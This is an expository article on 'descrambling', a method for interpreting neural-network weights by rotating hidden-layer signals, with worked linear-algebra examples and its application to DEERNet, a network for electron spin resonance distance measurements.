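# Descrambling neural networks: what it can explain and where it fails

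## Neural network layers and the arbitrary order of hidden neurons

Descrambling is a method for interpreting the weights of a trained neural network, the tables of numbers that training adjusts. It looks for a rotation that makes the signals inside the network orderly (smooth, for example), and then reads the weights in their rotated form. Amey, Keeley and colleagues proposed the method in a preprint, *Neural network interpretation using descrambler groups* (2019), and published a revised version under the same title in *PNAS* (2021). Their main test case was DEERNet, a small network that turns an electron spin resonance signal into a distribution of distances within a molecule. Sule, Spencer and Czaja (2024), in *On the limits of neural network explainability via descrambling*, later worked out exactly what the method computes and found it more familiar than the original presentation suggested.

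The method exists because the units in the middle of a neural network come in no particular order. Seeing why takes a little notation.

### What a layer computes

A fully connected network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A layer works in two steps. It multiplies the incoming list by a weight matrix, so that every number in the result is a weighted sum of all the numbers that came in. Then it applies an activation function, a fixed nonlinear curve, to each sum separately. One such sum together with its curve is a neuron. With x for the input and y for the output, Amey and colleagues write the whole network as

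y = Fₙ Wₙ Fₙ₋₁ Wₙ₋₁ ⋯ F₁ W₁ x

which one reads from right to left: W₁ multiplies x, F₁ bends the result, W₂ multiplies what comes out of that, and so on. Training changes the weight matrices W and leaves the activation functions F alone.

Every layer before the last is hidden, meaning its outputs stay inside the network. A layer's preactivations are the sums it computes before applying the activation function. To study layer k, we run the whole data set X through the network, with one input per column, and collect the layer's preactivations in an array S = Wₖ Fₖ₋₁ ⋯ F₁ W₁ X. Descrambling rotates this array, which has one row for each neuron and one column for each input.

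(Most networks also add a constant, called a bias, to each sum. The formula omits it because a bias is the same thing as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, use the same device.)

The simplest DEERNet has two layers. It takes a signal sampled at 256 moments and outputs a probability density at 256 distances. The hidden layer can be reduced to 80 neurons and uses the tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The output layer uses a function whose values are always positive.

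### Swapping two hidden neurons

A much smaller example network has two inputs, three hidden neurons and two outputs. The hidden activation function replaces negative numbers with zero, and the output layer has no activation function. For the input (2, 1), the network computes the following.

| Hidden neuron | Weights in (row of W₁) | Preactivation | After activation | Weights out (column of W₂) |
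|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 4 | 4 | 2, 1 |
| B | 3, −1 | 5 | 5 | −1, 1 |
| C | −1, 1 | −1 | 0 | 3, −2 |

The first output is 4·2 + 5·(−1) + 0·3 = 3 and the second is 4·1 + 5·1 + 0·(−2) = 9.

Now swap A and C. This exchanges the first and third rows of W₁ and the first and third columns of W₂. The hidden signal, which was (4, 5, 0), becomes (0, 5, 4), and the outputs are 0·3 + 5·(−1) + 4·2 = 3 and 0·(−2) + 5·1 + 4·1 = 9, exactly as before. All the swap did was to write the lines of the table in a different order, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. (Swapping the rows of W₁ without the columns of W₂ does break the network: the outputs become 7 and −3.)

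The same holds for any input and any reordering. Let P be a permutation matrix, a matrix of zeros and ones that reorders a list. The reordered network computes W₂Pᵀ F(PW₁x). F applies the same function to each entry separately, so reordering before F gives the same result as reordering after it. The output is therefore W₂PᵀP F(W₁x), which equals the original W₂F(W₁x) because PᵀP is the identity matrix. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) contains this proof for two layers. An appendix to *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) extends it to any depth, with a separate reordering for each hidden layer. The inputs and outputs must stay in their original order, because reordering them would change the function.

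Three neurons can be ordered in 6 ways and eighty in about 7 × 10¹¹⁸, and all of those orders give a DEERNet with the same outputs. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists another standard symmetry for networks that use tanh. Flipping the sign of all the weights into a neuron and all the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged, because the two flips cancel. Some of the other symmetries it lists change the hidden activity far more than reordering does. Theiss and colleagues built networks that compute exactly the same function, although the similarities between hidden responses to different inputs in one network are nearly uncorrelated with those in another. They achieved this, which reordering alone cannot do, by adding surplus neurons that contribute nothing to the output.

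Training doesn't favor any particular order of the hidden neurons. It starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the output error, which is the same for every order. Each neuron's position is therefore arbitrary and depends on the random starting weights.

DEERNet's inputs are ordered by time and its outputs by distance, because the people who prepared the data arranged them that way. The columns of W₁, which face the input, are therefore ordered, while its rows, which face the hidden layer, are in arbitrary order. In W₂, the rows are ordered and the columns are arbitrary. In a deeper network, every matrix between the first and last is arbitrary on both sides, since hidden neurons "have no inherent ordering" (*Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals*, 2023). Amey and colleagues call such weight matrices scrambled. The side of a matrix that faces a hidden layer is its hidden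 dimension.

### Rotations, singular values and principal components

Reordering neurons is a special case of a transformation that preserves lengths and angles. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (Chen, 2026) compares a matrix that preserves them with one that doesn't. The matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) rotates the plane by 90 degrees, sending (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0). It also sends (3, 4) to (−4, 3), and both have length 5. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) is a shear. It leaves (1, 0) unchanged but sends (0, 1) to (1, 1), so the right angle between the two vectors becomes 45 degrees and the second vector's length grows from 1 to about 1.41.

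Matrices of the first kind, which keep all lengths and angles, are called orthogonal. A matrix P is orthogonal when its transpose (the matrix with its rows and columns exchanged) undoes it, so PᵀP = I, where I is the matrix that changes nothing. Some orthogonal matrices are reflections, such as the one that swaps two coordinates, but it is convenient to call them all rotations.

Every reordering of neurons is then a rotation, but most rotations also blend signals. A turn by 45 degrees replaces the signals s₁ and s₂ of two neurons with (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₂ − s₁)/√2. *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) gives the example of the point (2, 2), which has coordinates 2√2 and 0 along axes turned by 45 degrees. The point is unchanged, but it now has only one nonzero coordinate. The hope is that rotating hidden signals will simplify their description in the same way. However,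 the swap in the table justifies only reorderings, because an activation function acts on each neuron separately and does not generally commute with blending.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) factors a matrix W into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation, written W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular input patterns, the columns of U are the perpendicular output patterns they produce, and the diagonal entries of Σ are the gains. For example, the matrix with rows (6, 8) and (−4, 3) turns the input pattern (0.6, 0.8) into (10, 0) and the input pattern (−0.8, 0.6) into (0, 5). The gains are therefore 10 and 5, and the output patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

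Suppose this matrix feeds a hidden layer and we swap the two neurons, which swaps the matrix's rows. The input patterns and gains stay the same, but the pattern with gain 10 now comes out along (0, 1). In general, PW = (PU)ΣVᵀ, so a rotation on the hidden side changes only U. Amey and colleagues warn that the singular vectors of a scrambled matrix are also scrambled, so the SVD is informative only after descrambling. For a first layer, this warning applies to U but not to V, which is indexed by time and does not change when the hidden neurons are rotated.

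Principal components apply the same idea to signals. Suppose two hidden neurons have the preactivations (3, 1) for one input and (1, 3) for another. The autocorrelation matrix SSᵀ/N averages the products of the neurons' signals over the N inputs. Here its rows are (5, 3) and (3, 5). Its eigenvectors, the directions it stretches without turning, are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues 8 and 2. Each eigenvalue is the signal's mean square along that direction. These perpendicular directions, sorted from largest to smallest eigenvalue, are the principal components. They are also the columns of U in the SVD of S. This U need not match the U of the weight matrix.

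Textbook principal component analysis first subtracts the mean of each row. Sule and colleagues do not, and the difference can be large. In the example, subtracting the mean (2, 2) leaves (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The strength of the direction (1, 1)/√2 falls from 8 to 0, so only the weaker component remains.

### Waves and the Fourier transform of a matrix

Sines and cosines give another set of perpendicular directions, which does not depend on the data. On two points there are two waves, the constant (1, 1)/√2 and the alternation (1, −1)/√2. For example, the signal (3, 1) is 2(1, 1) + (1, −1). On four points there is a constant, a cosine and a sine that each complete one cycle, and an alternation. In general, there are n waves on n points. Sorted from slowest to fastest and written as the columns of a matrix T, they form the wave basis. T is orthogonal, so converting a signal to its wave content,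 or back, is another rotation.

A signal's frequency is meaningful only if the order of its points is. The four-point signal (1, 1, −1, −1) consists purely of one-cycle waves. Swapping its second and third entries gives (1, −1, 1, −1), the fastest wave that four points can represent. If the points are hidden neurons, both signals come from the same network, and the difference in frequency reflects only how the neurons are numbered.

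We can write both the input and the output of a weight matrix as sums of waves. If y = Wx, then Tᵀy = (TᵀWT)(Tᵀx), so the matrix TᵀWT maps input frequencies to output frequencies. If the input and output differ in length, each needs a T of its own size. Up to conventions, TᵀWT is the two-dimensional Fourier transform of W. Amey and colleagues use the complex version, which stores the sine and cosine of a given frequency in one number, and plot only the magnitudes of the entries. The entry in row i and column j measures how much of wave j in the input leaves the layer as wave i.

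A two-point signal is enough to show what filters look like after the transform. The matrix with ½ in all four places turns (3, 1) into (2, 2). Its transform has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), so the layer is a low-pass filter that keeps the constant part of the signal and removes the alternating part. If the two off-diagonal entries are −½ instead, the matrix turns (3, 1) into (1, −1). Its transform then has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), so the layer removes the constant part. Engineers call this filter a notch at zero frequency.

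Hidden neurons can make this reading misleading. Flipping the sign of the low-pass matrix's second row doesn't change a tanh network's function, as long as that neuron's outgoing weights flip too. But the transform's rows become (0, 0) and (1, 0), so the layer looks as if it converts constant signals into alternating ones. To read frequencies on a hidden side, we must first choose an arrangement of the hidden signals. Descrambling chooses it by optimising a numerical score of readability.

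### Three views of descrambling

Amey and colleagues hold that descrambling reads out what the network learned, and on that basis they declared DEERNet "completely interpreted". Sule and colleagues proved that, when the score is smoothness, descrambling is equivalent to principal component analysis of the preactivations, displayed in a wave basis that the analyst chose beforehand. A third view, based on drawbacks that they concede in their conclusion, is that no rotation of a layer is enough, because what a network does may be nonlinear or spread across several layers.

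## The descrambling method as its authors propose it

Amey and colleagues start by assuming that neural networks are interpretable. By this they mean that for every layer, some transformation P, the descrambler, puts the layer's signals into a form from which a competent person can see what the network has done up to that point. They don't prove that such a form exists; the method searches for it. Because the search returns a P for any network at all, only a readable result can confirm the assumption.

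Keeley, one of the method's four authors, later restated it in his doctoral thesis, *An Application of Artificial Intelligence to a Linear Inverse Problem* (2024), with an example of what a readable form might be. The example uses the matrix with rows (0.7071, −0.7071) and (0.7071, 0.7071). This matrix rotates its input by 45 degrees, though its four numbers don't suggest any simple function. Rotating the output back by 45 degrees leaves the identity matrix, which passes its input through unchanged. Training does not determine the coordinates in which the numbers in a weight matrix make sense.

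(A tidy matrix is cheap, though. If we may rotate both the input and the output of a weight matrix W = UΣVᵀ, then UᵀWV = Σ, so every matrix can become diagonal. This is a reason to judge a descrambler by what it does to the signals, which is what the authors mostly do.)

### Which transformations qualify

P has to be linear, so that descrambling a + b gives the same result as descrambling a and b separately and adding the results. It also has to be invertible, so that no information is lost. Doing nothing should count as a descrambler, and so should applying one descrambler after another. A set of transformations with these properties is a group, and the authors call theirs the descrambler group. For a layer of d neurons, it must be a subgroup of the general linear group, which consists of all invertible d × d matrices.

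The group should also contain the reorderings of the neurons, since their arbitrary order is the original problem. Reorderings alone would not suit an optimiser, because they are isolated from one another and it can't move between them in small steps. Amey and colleagues therefore wanted a continuous, connected group, and chose SO(d), the orthogonal matrices with determinant +1, which are rotations without reflections. They give two reasons for the choice. The first is that physical signals often have several equally good descriptions that differ only by an orthogonal transformation, as a signal and its cosine transform do. The second is that a finite set of real numbers describes every member of SO(d) smoothly. The set has d(d − 1)/2 numbers, or 3,160 for DEERNet's 80 hidden neurons.

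SO(d) does not strictly meet the requirement that the group contain all reorderings of the neurons. Swapping two neurons is a reflection, with determinant −1, so SO(d) contains only half of all reorderings. Amey and colleagues write in the preprint that the group "must" contain them all, and in the published version that it "should". The missing reorderings don't matter for the smoothness criterion, because a constant signal has a second derivative of zero. We can therefore flip the sign of the constant part of all the rotated signals without affecting their smoothness, and this flip turns any reflection into a proper rotation with the same score.

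### Where the rotation enters the network

To read a layer without disturbing the network, the authors insert P⁻¹P, which equals the identity, into the chain of layers. It can go before the activation function or after it:

Y = Fₙ Wₙ ⋯ Fₖ P⁻¹ (P Wₖ) ⋯ F₁ W₁ X

Y = Fₙ Wₙ ⋯ (Wₖ₊₁ P⁻¹) P Fₖ Wₖ ⋯ F₁ W₁ X

Placing P before the activation function rotates the preactivations, and the matrix to interpret is then PWₖ. Placing P after it rotates the layer's outputs, and the matrix to interpret is then Wₖ₊₁P⁻¹. In the two-layer DEERNet, the first placement therefore puts the rows of W₁ in order, and the second the columns of W₂.

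P⁻¹ returns the signals to the original neurons before Fₖ acts on them. If we replaced Wₖ with PWₖ and left out P⁻¹, the network's output would generally change, because most rotations don't commute with the activation function.

Keeley writes the descrambled form of a weight matrix W as LWRᵀ, choosing L to smooth the layer's own preactivations and R to smooth the signals from the layer before. The first layer needs only L, because its input is already in time order, and the last layer needs only R. Middle layers need both. Because neighbouring layers have separate rotations, the step between two descrambled matrices applies the earlier layer's Lᵀ, then the activation function F, then the later layer's R. Each descrambled matrix makes a single layer readable, but chaining the matrices with F alone doesn't reproduce the network.

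### The smoothness criterion

To choose one P from a whole group, we need a number that measures readability, called the descrambling criterion. Amey and colleagues let the user choose this criterion and warn that doing so may take "much creativity". Their suggestions include periodicity, locality, Shannon entropy and, for images, agreement with the usual statistics of brightness and colour.

DEERNet processes signals that vary over time, so they chose smoothness. They reason that a transformation which makes the intermediate signals smooth for every input in a large library is also likely to make them physically meaningful. With S for the array of preactivations and D for a matrix that takes the second derivative, the descrambler is

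P = arg min ‖DPS‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries. Each column of PS is the hidden layer's rotated response to one input. The second derivative runs down the column, from one hidden position to the next, and measures how sharply the response bends.

The four-point signals from the discussion of waves give a rough idea of the scores if we use a simple version of D that adds a point's two neighbours and subtracts twice the point itself, treating the first and last points as neighbours. The signal (1, −1, 1, −1) gives (−4, 4, −4, 4) and scores 64. Reordered as (1, 1, −1, −1), it gives (−2, −2, 2, 2) and scores 16. A rotation can reduce the score to 0 by turning the signal into (1, 1, 1, 1), which has the same length.

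So a rotation can easily smooth a single signal, whatever the network has learned. Smoothing the responses to every input with the same rotation is harder. Rotations preserve angles, so two perpendicular responses can't both become constant. The method uses a Fourier version of D, which also joins the ends of the hidden layer into a ring. Its penalty grows with the fourth power of frequency, so a wave that oscillates twice as fast is penalized 16 times as much at the same amplitude.

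Without any restriction on P, the best answer would be P = 0, which makes every signal perfectly smooth by erasing it. Amey and colleagues give this as the reason for working within a group, where P can't be singular. Keeley's explanation is better because it also rules out shrinking the signals. The matrix P = 0.001·I is invertible, but it divides the score by a million without changing the signals' shape. Keeley therefore requires P to be orthogonal, which keeps every signal at its original length, so P can lower the score only by changing the signals' shape.

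### Why the method smooths signals and not weights

The authors point out that an interpretable weight matrix doesn't have to be smooth as long as its output signals are intelligible. They therefore neither minimise ‖DPWₖ‖², which would make the matrix itself smooth, nor add a smoothness penalty to the weights during training.

Suppose a layer has two inputs, two hidden neurons and a weight matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the two inputs are always equal in the data. Both columns, (2, 0) and (0, 2), are uneven, but an input of (1, 1) produces the constant signal (2, 2). Smoothing the weights would penalise the layer for its response to inputs that never occur.

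A drawback is that the descrambler P depends on the data as well as the network, so the same weights can have a different P with a different set of inputs. Sule and colleagues accordingly write the descrambler as a function of the criterion, the group, the layer, the data and the number of inputs.

For DEERNet's second layer, Amey and colleagues minimised the second derivative of the first layer's output signals together with the second derivative of W₂ along its hidden dimension. The W₂ term favours smooth weights, although they had said an interpretable matrix needn't have them. Keeley's formula for the same layer omits this term and uses only the signals.

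### Searching over rotations

An optimiser that changed the entries of P one by one would soon leave the set of rotations. Amey and colleagues get around this by describing P through a second matrix Q, which is antisymmetric: Qᵀ = −Q, so the entries below the diagonal are the negatives of those above it. The Cayley transform turns any such Q into a rotation:

P = (1 − Q)/(1 + Q) = (I + Q)⁻¹(I − Q)

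The transpose of P is (I + Q)(I − Q)⁻¹, and the factors commute, so PᵀP = I. The optimiser can therefore change the entries above the diagonal of Q freely, and P remains a rotation.

With two hidden neurons, Q has rows (0, q) and (−q, 0), so the search is over the single number q. The corresponding P rotates the plane by an angle of 2 arctan q. Suppose the preactivations for two inputs are (10, −5) and (11, 2). On two points, the smoothness criterion is proportional to the squared difference between the two entries, summed over the inputs.

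| q | Angle of rotation | Rotated signals | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | (10, −5) and (11, 2) | 306 |
| ½ | about 53° | (10, 5) and (5, 10) | 50 |
| 1 | 90° | (5, 10) and (−2, 11) | 194 |

The minimum is at q = ½. No rotation can make both signals constant, because that would require them to be parallel.

The more usual way to make a rotation from an antisymmetric matrix is the matrix exponential, P = exp(Q). The authors rejected it because its derivatives take a lot of computation and it loses accuracy in ordinary computer arithmetic. The Cayley transform cannot produce a half turn of the plane, which would need an infinite q. But it can come as close as we like, so this matters little in practice.

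To move Q in the right direction, the optimiser needs the gradient of the score η = ‖DPS‖². The chain rule splits the calculation in two. The derivative of the score with respect to P is 2DᵀD P SSᵀ. A small change dQ in Q changes P by −(I + Q)⁻¹ dQ (I + P). Together they give

∂η/∂Q = −2 (I + Q)⁻ᵀ [DᵀD] P [SSᵀ] (I + P)ᵀ

(This formula treats all entries of Q as independent. Since the entries below the diagonal mirror those above it, the gradient for a free entry is the difference between the two corresponding entries of the formula. At q = 0 in the example, and with the sum of squared differences as the score, this difference is −768, so increasing q lowers the score.)

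The two matrices in square brackets don't change during the search, so they need to be computed only once. After that, the amount of computation in each step depends on the width of the layer, not on the amount of data. According to the preprint's supplement, DEERNet's training database contains 100,000 simulated signals, so for 80 hidden neurons S contains 8 million numbers, but SSᵀ contains only 6,400. SSᵀ is also a sum over the inputs, so the computer can accumulate it in batches without storing S. Amey and colleagues conclude that any hardware capable of training a network can also descramble it.

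### The procedure in full

For the output side of layer k and the smoothness criterion, the method amounts to the following.

1. Run the data X through the network and collect the preactivations S of layer k.
2. Compute SSᵀ, in batches if necessary, and DᵀD.
3. Set Q = 0, so that P = I and the signals start out unrotated.
4. Compute P = (I + Q)⁻¹(I − Q), the score and its gradient.
5. Update the entries of Q above the diagonal, and fill in those below with the opposite signs.
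6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the score stops falling.
7. Compute PWₖ and try to recognise what it does, for example from its Fourier transform or its singular vectors.

For the input side of the next layer, S in step 1 becomes the outputs of the activation function, and step 7 uses Wₖ₊₁P⁻¹. The authors use L-BFGS for step 5, a standard optimiser that estimates the curvature of the score from its recent gradients. The starting point in step 3 comes from Sule and colleagues, who describe it as beginning from "no explanation". They also show that the problem has several equally good minima and that a formula built from principal components and waves gives one of them without a search.

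Steps 1 to 6 are automatic once someone has chosen a criterion, but step 7 is not. For DEERNet, step 7 required people who knew the physics of the experiment and the theory of digital filters.

### Criteria for signals that are not smooth

Smoothness is the wrong criterion for a layer whose signals are already in the frequency domain, because a recording's strength at one frequency needn't resemble its strength at the next. Amey and colleagues encountered this problem in a network that removes noise from speech recordings. The network's input covers 129 frequencies at 8 successive moments, joined end to end into a list of 1,032 numbers.

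If such a layer mostly weakens some frequencies and keeps others, it is reasonable to look for hidden coordinates in which each output resembles the input at the same position. The weight matrix should then be nearly diagonal. The authors offer two criteria for this, and both call for a maximum:

- the maximum diagonal sum, Tr(PW), which adds up the diagonal entries of the rotated matrix;
- the maximum diagonal norm, ‖diag(PW)‖², which adds up their squares.

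We can try both on the matrix with rows (6, 8) and (−4, 3), which has gains of 10 and 5. Its diagonal sum is 9. The rotation with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) changes the matrix to rows (6.8, 2.4) and (2.4, 8.2). The diagonal sum is now 15, which equals the sum of the gains and is the most any rotation can achieve. The same rotation raises the squared diagonal norm from 45 to about 113. A rotation never changes the sum of the squares of all the entries, which is 125 here, so the diagonal now accounts for about 91% of that sum.

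The two criteria differ in how they treat signs. A diagonal entry of −5 lowers the sum but counts as much as +5 in the norm. The sum therefore suits a layer that should preserve the signs of the signals it passes on, and the norm suits one where only the strength of the connection matters. The authors used the norm for the speech network. They had first averaged the raw weights over the 8 moments and seen what looked like a frequency filter.

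The search works as before, with a different middle factor in the gradient: Wᵀ for the diagonal sum and, for the diagonal norm, Wᵀ with each row multiplied by twice the matching diagonal entry. But neither criterion uses the signals at all. Both measure the weights, so they don't depend on the data, and the authors' case for judging a descrambler by signals doesn't cover them. They also build in a hypothesis about the layer, since one has to suspect that it acts as a frequency-by-frequency filter before it makes sense to ask for a diagonal. Keeley keeps only the diagonal sum. (His formula asks for the minimum, but his text makes clear that he means the maximum.)

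### How the authors compare it with other methods

Amey and colleagues distinguish descrambling from two well-known families of interpretability methods. A saliency map marks the parts of an input that most affect the output. A concept activation vector is a direction in a layer's signals that stands for a concept people can name, such as stripes. They say these methods suit networks that detect or classify objects, where there are concepts to find. DEERNet turns one abstract signal into another, and nobody has names for the intermediate signals. Keeley adds that there is little work on explaining regression networks, which output quantities instead of categories.

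They also object to explaining networks with derivatives. Differentiating a network with respect to an input means nudging that input and watching the result, which they call "poke it with a stick" empiricism. In their view, this can explain why a network gave an answer but not how it computed it. That distinction is real for a deep network as a whole, but for one layer it is mostly a matter of coordinates. The derivative of a layer's preactivations with respect to its input is the weight matrix Wₖ, and the derivative of the rotated preactivations is PWₖ. A descrambled matrix therefore contains the same sensitivities as the raw one. Descrambling contributes a choice of coordinates in which a person might see a pattern in all the sensitivities together.

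The authors also claim that descrambling improves on the plain SVD of a weight matrix. They say the SVD of a scrambled matrix shows only its rank, the number of nonzero gains, which helps in choosing a layer's size but doesn't show what the layer does. This claim is too strong for a first layer, whose input patterns are already in time order, so descrambling has its clearest advantage in middle layers.

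Amey and colleagues present descrambling as a supplement to the empirical methods, not a replacement. They recommend first establishing the role of each layer by existing methods, then descrambling its weight matrix to find out the details. They give this advice because it took a lot of expert knowledge to recognise what the descrambled matrices were doing, which they call a "discomfiting" feature of their work. They admit that a nonspecialist might find a descrambled matrix as baffling as a raw one, but they count it as progress that specialists are no longer baffled.

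Their later descriptions of the result are more modest than "completely interpreted". *Neural networks in pulsed dipolar spectroscopy*, a practical guide by Keeley, Choudhury, Kuprov and colleagues (2021), calls DEERNet "not fully transparent" but "translucent". In his thesis, Keeley says that, to the best of his knowledge, the two-layer network is fully descrambled, but he calls the interpretations subjective and dependent on prior knowledge of the problem. He writes that whether the descrambled matrices are intelligible is "still a matter of debate".

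## What descrambling showed in networks for spectroscopy and speech

The case for descrambling rests mostly on DEERNet. Amey and colleagues could recognise what its descrambled matrices did because they already knew where its input signals come from and what processing is needed to turn them into distances.

### The DEER experiment and its integral equation

Double electron-electron resonance (DEER) measures the distance between two unpaired electrons in a molecule such as a protein, over a range of roughly 1.5 to 8 nanometres. If a protein has no unpaired electrons, chemists attach small tags that carry them. The two electrons act on each other like small magnets, which makes the measured signal oscillate. The frequency is proportional to 1/r³, where r is that distance, so doubling the distance makes the oscillation eight times slower.

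The frequency also depends on the angle θ between the magnetic field and the line joining the electrons. A frozen sample contains molecules at every angle, so the signal for one distance is an average over θ:

γ(r, t) = average of cos[D(1 − 3cos²θ)t], with D proportional to 1/r³

Flexible molecules have a whole distribution of distances, p(r). Adding up the contributions of all distances gives

d(t) = ∫ p(r) γ(r, t) dr

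This is a Fredholm integral equation, and γ is its kernel. The spectrometer doesn't record d(t) on its own, however. Worswick, Spencer and colleagues (2018), in *Deep neural network processing of DEER data*, model the recorded signal as

v(t) = [1 − λ + λd(t)] b(t) + n(t)

Here λ is the modulation depth, which sets how much of the signal oscillates. The background b(t) is a slow decay caused by electrons in other molecules, and n(t) is noise. DEERNet has to recover p(r) from v(t).

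Computing d(t) from p(r) is easy, but the reverse problem is ill-posed, meaning that a tiny change in the signal can cause a large change in the answer. Suppose there are only two possible distances, A and B, and we measure the signal at two moments. A alone would give (1, 1) and B alone (1, 1.01), so equal amounts of both would give (1, 1.005). If noise raises the second value to 1.01, the only exact solution is 100% B. If noise raises it to 1.015, the solution is 150% B and −50% A, which is impossible because probabilities must lie between 0 and 100%.

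The SVD gives gains of about 2.005 and 0.005 for the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.01). Solving the equation means dividing by these gains, so noise along the weak direction grows 200-fold. Dropping the weak direction makes the answer stable, but it no longer distinguishes the signals (1, 1.005) and (1, 1.01), which both give about 50% A and 50% B.

Dropping or damping weak directions is called spectral filtering. It is a form of regularisation, which stabilises an ill-posed problem by adding assumptions. DEER usually uses Tikhonov regularisation, which penalises the squared second derivative of the distance distribution p(r). The smoothness criterion of descrambling applies the same penalty to hidden signals. Worswick and colleagues note that Tikhonov regularisation broadens narrow peaks and artificially splits broad ones.

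### How DEERNet was built

The distance distributions of real samples are rarely known, so Worswick and colleagues trained their networks on simulations. They drew random distributions with up to three peaks, computed d(t) from the integral, and added a random background and noise. The networks learned to recover the distributions from the resulting signals. Amey and colleagues generated their 100,000 training signals the same way.

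The two-layer network uses tanh after its first weight matrix and the log-sigmoid function, g(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), after its second. The values of g lie between 0 and 1, so the network can't output a negative probability density. Amey and colleagues could shrink the hidden layer from 256 neurons to 80 because the other directions had insignificant gains. This leaves 40,960 weights instead of 131,072. (Training a network with a narrow layer from the start has a small cost. In three-layer networks, Worswick and colleagues found a mean relative error of 8.6% with 64 neurons in the middle and 7.7% with 256.)

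The two-layer network is the simplest to interpret but the least accurate of the plain networks in the 2018 comparison, with a mean error of 9.0%, against 6.9% for five layers. The deeper networks also passed a test of whether they had merely memorised typical shapes. When Worswick and colleagues gave a signal made from four peaks to an ensemble trained on at most three, all of its networks returned four.

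More than two years before the descrambling article appeared in *PNAS*, Worswick and colleagues split the task into removing noise, rejecting the background and inverting the integral. They argued that a small network was well suited to all three operations. The interpretation of the two-layer network contains the same operations. This agreement counts in favour of the interpretation, since a network that solves the problem has to deal with noise and background, but it also means that the interpreters knew which operations to look for.

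### The first matrix as a filter

The raw first matrix looks like noise. In the descrambled matrix, Amey and colleagues saw a pattern of interlocking waves, which suggested that the layer was converting frequencies. They therefore computed the matrix's two-dimensional Fourier transform and concluded from a plot of the magnitudes that the layer does three things.

It acts as a low-pass filter, which removes noise because the oscillations that encode the distances are slower than most of the noise. It also has a notch at zero frequency, which removes the non-oscillating background. Long distances are hard to separate from the background because they produce slow oscillations, a difficulty that Keeley and colleagues say affects every DEER method.

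The third operation rearranges frequencies. An ordinary filter strengthens or weakens each frequency but leaves it where it is, so its Fourier transform has large entries only on a straight diagonal. In DEERNet's first matrix, the large entries appeared to follow a curve. Amey and colleagues drew a cubic curve over them and concluded that the layer effectively takes the cube root of the frequency. They give no numerical measure of how well the curve fits.

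The cube root makes physical sense because it would make the output frequency proportional to 1/r instead of 1/r³, where r is the distance. For example, distances of 20, 40 and 80 ångströms produce frequencies in the ratio 64:8:1, and their cube roots are in the ratio 4:2:1. Between 15 and 80 ångströms, the cube root reduces the range of frequencies from about 150:1 to a little over 5:1.

Amey and colleagues call all three operations linear filters. The frequency rearrangement is linear, but it isn't a filter in the usual sense, because a filter can't move a signal to another frequency. Keeley is more careful in his thesis, where he compares the descrambled matrix with a Toeplitz matrix, the standard form of a filter, which has the same number all along each diagonal. DEERNet's matrix resembles one, but its entries follow curved paths, which he takes as a sign of the rearrangement.

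The output frequencies in this plot exist only because descrambling orders the hidden signals, so part of the pattern may come from the smoothness criterion. However, Sule and colleagues recovered the notch without running an optimiser.

### The second matrix as a map from time to distance

If the first layer only filters the signal and shifts its frequencies, its output is still a signal in time, so Amey and colleagues expected the second layer's matrix to contain a transformation from time to distance. After descrambling the hidden side of that matrix, they found that the weights for each output distance form a wave along the hidden dimension, and that the wave oscillates faster for shorter distances.

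Each output is a weighted sum of the hidden signals, so it is large when those signals match the wave in its weights. This is how one would look for a distance by its frequency. A Fourier transform works the same way, with exact sines and cosines as the waves. The preprint called the second matrix a "Fourier-like transform", while the published article calls it a time–distance transform.

Next, Amey and colleagues noticed that the rows of the descrambled matrix are approximately perpendicular to one another, as are its columns, which led them to compute the SVD. With 80 hidden neurons, the 256 rows can't all be perpendicular, because an 80-dimensional space can contain at most 80 mutually perpendicular directions.

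The SVD's input patterns, which lie on the hidden side, were slightly distorted sinusoids. The paper attributes the distortion to imperfect training and describes the arrangement as frequency-division multiplexing, in which several messages share one line, each at its own frequency. In DEERNet, the messages would be the components of the distance distribution.

On the output side, the patterns looked to the authors like distorted Chebyshev polynomials. The first four are

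T₀ = 1, T₁ = x, T₂ = 2x² − 1, T₃ = 4x³ − 3x

The defining rule is Tₙ(cos φ) = cos nφ. For example, the cosine of 60° is 0.5 and the cosine of 120° is −0.5, so T₂(0.5) = −0.5. Between −1 and 1, the polynomials therefore oscillate like cosine waves squeezed together towards both ends.

Exact Chebyshev polynomials could not have appeared here. The patterns in an SVD are always perpendicular, but T₀ and T₂ are not when all points count equally, because their product averages −1/3 over the interval instead of 0. Legendre polynomials are perpendicular under equal weighting and have a similar wavy shape, and the authors don't report comparing the patterns with them. They say it is unclear why the network would use Chebyshev polynomials in particular. (These output patterns are also the same before and after descrambling, since a rotation of the hidden side leaves them alone.)

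Amey and colleagues use the polynomials to explain how DEERNet handles an ill-posed problem. A grid of 256 points can represent high-order polynomials, which oscillate rapidly, but the matrix uses only lower orders, so the result is fairly smooth. Dropping the weak direction stabilised the example with two distances in much the same way. The explanation requires only that the matrix produce a limited number of smooth patterns, whatever the exact family of polynomials.

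The final log-sigmoid function turns a sum of these patterns into peaks. It maps strongly negative values to nearly zero, so the troughs become flat and the crests remain. For example, a sum of −5 gives 0.007 and a sum of 1.1 gives 0.75.

These readings show why Amey and colleagues worried about how much expertise their method requires. A curve in a Fourier transform means little to someone who doesn't know that the frequency varies as 1/r³, and recognising Chebyshev polynomials in a set of distorted waves requires familiarity with them. To check their readings without relying on recognition alone, they built a replica of the network from standard filters and a regularised inversion of the integral.

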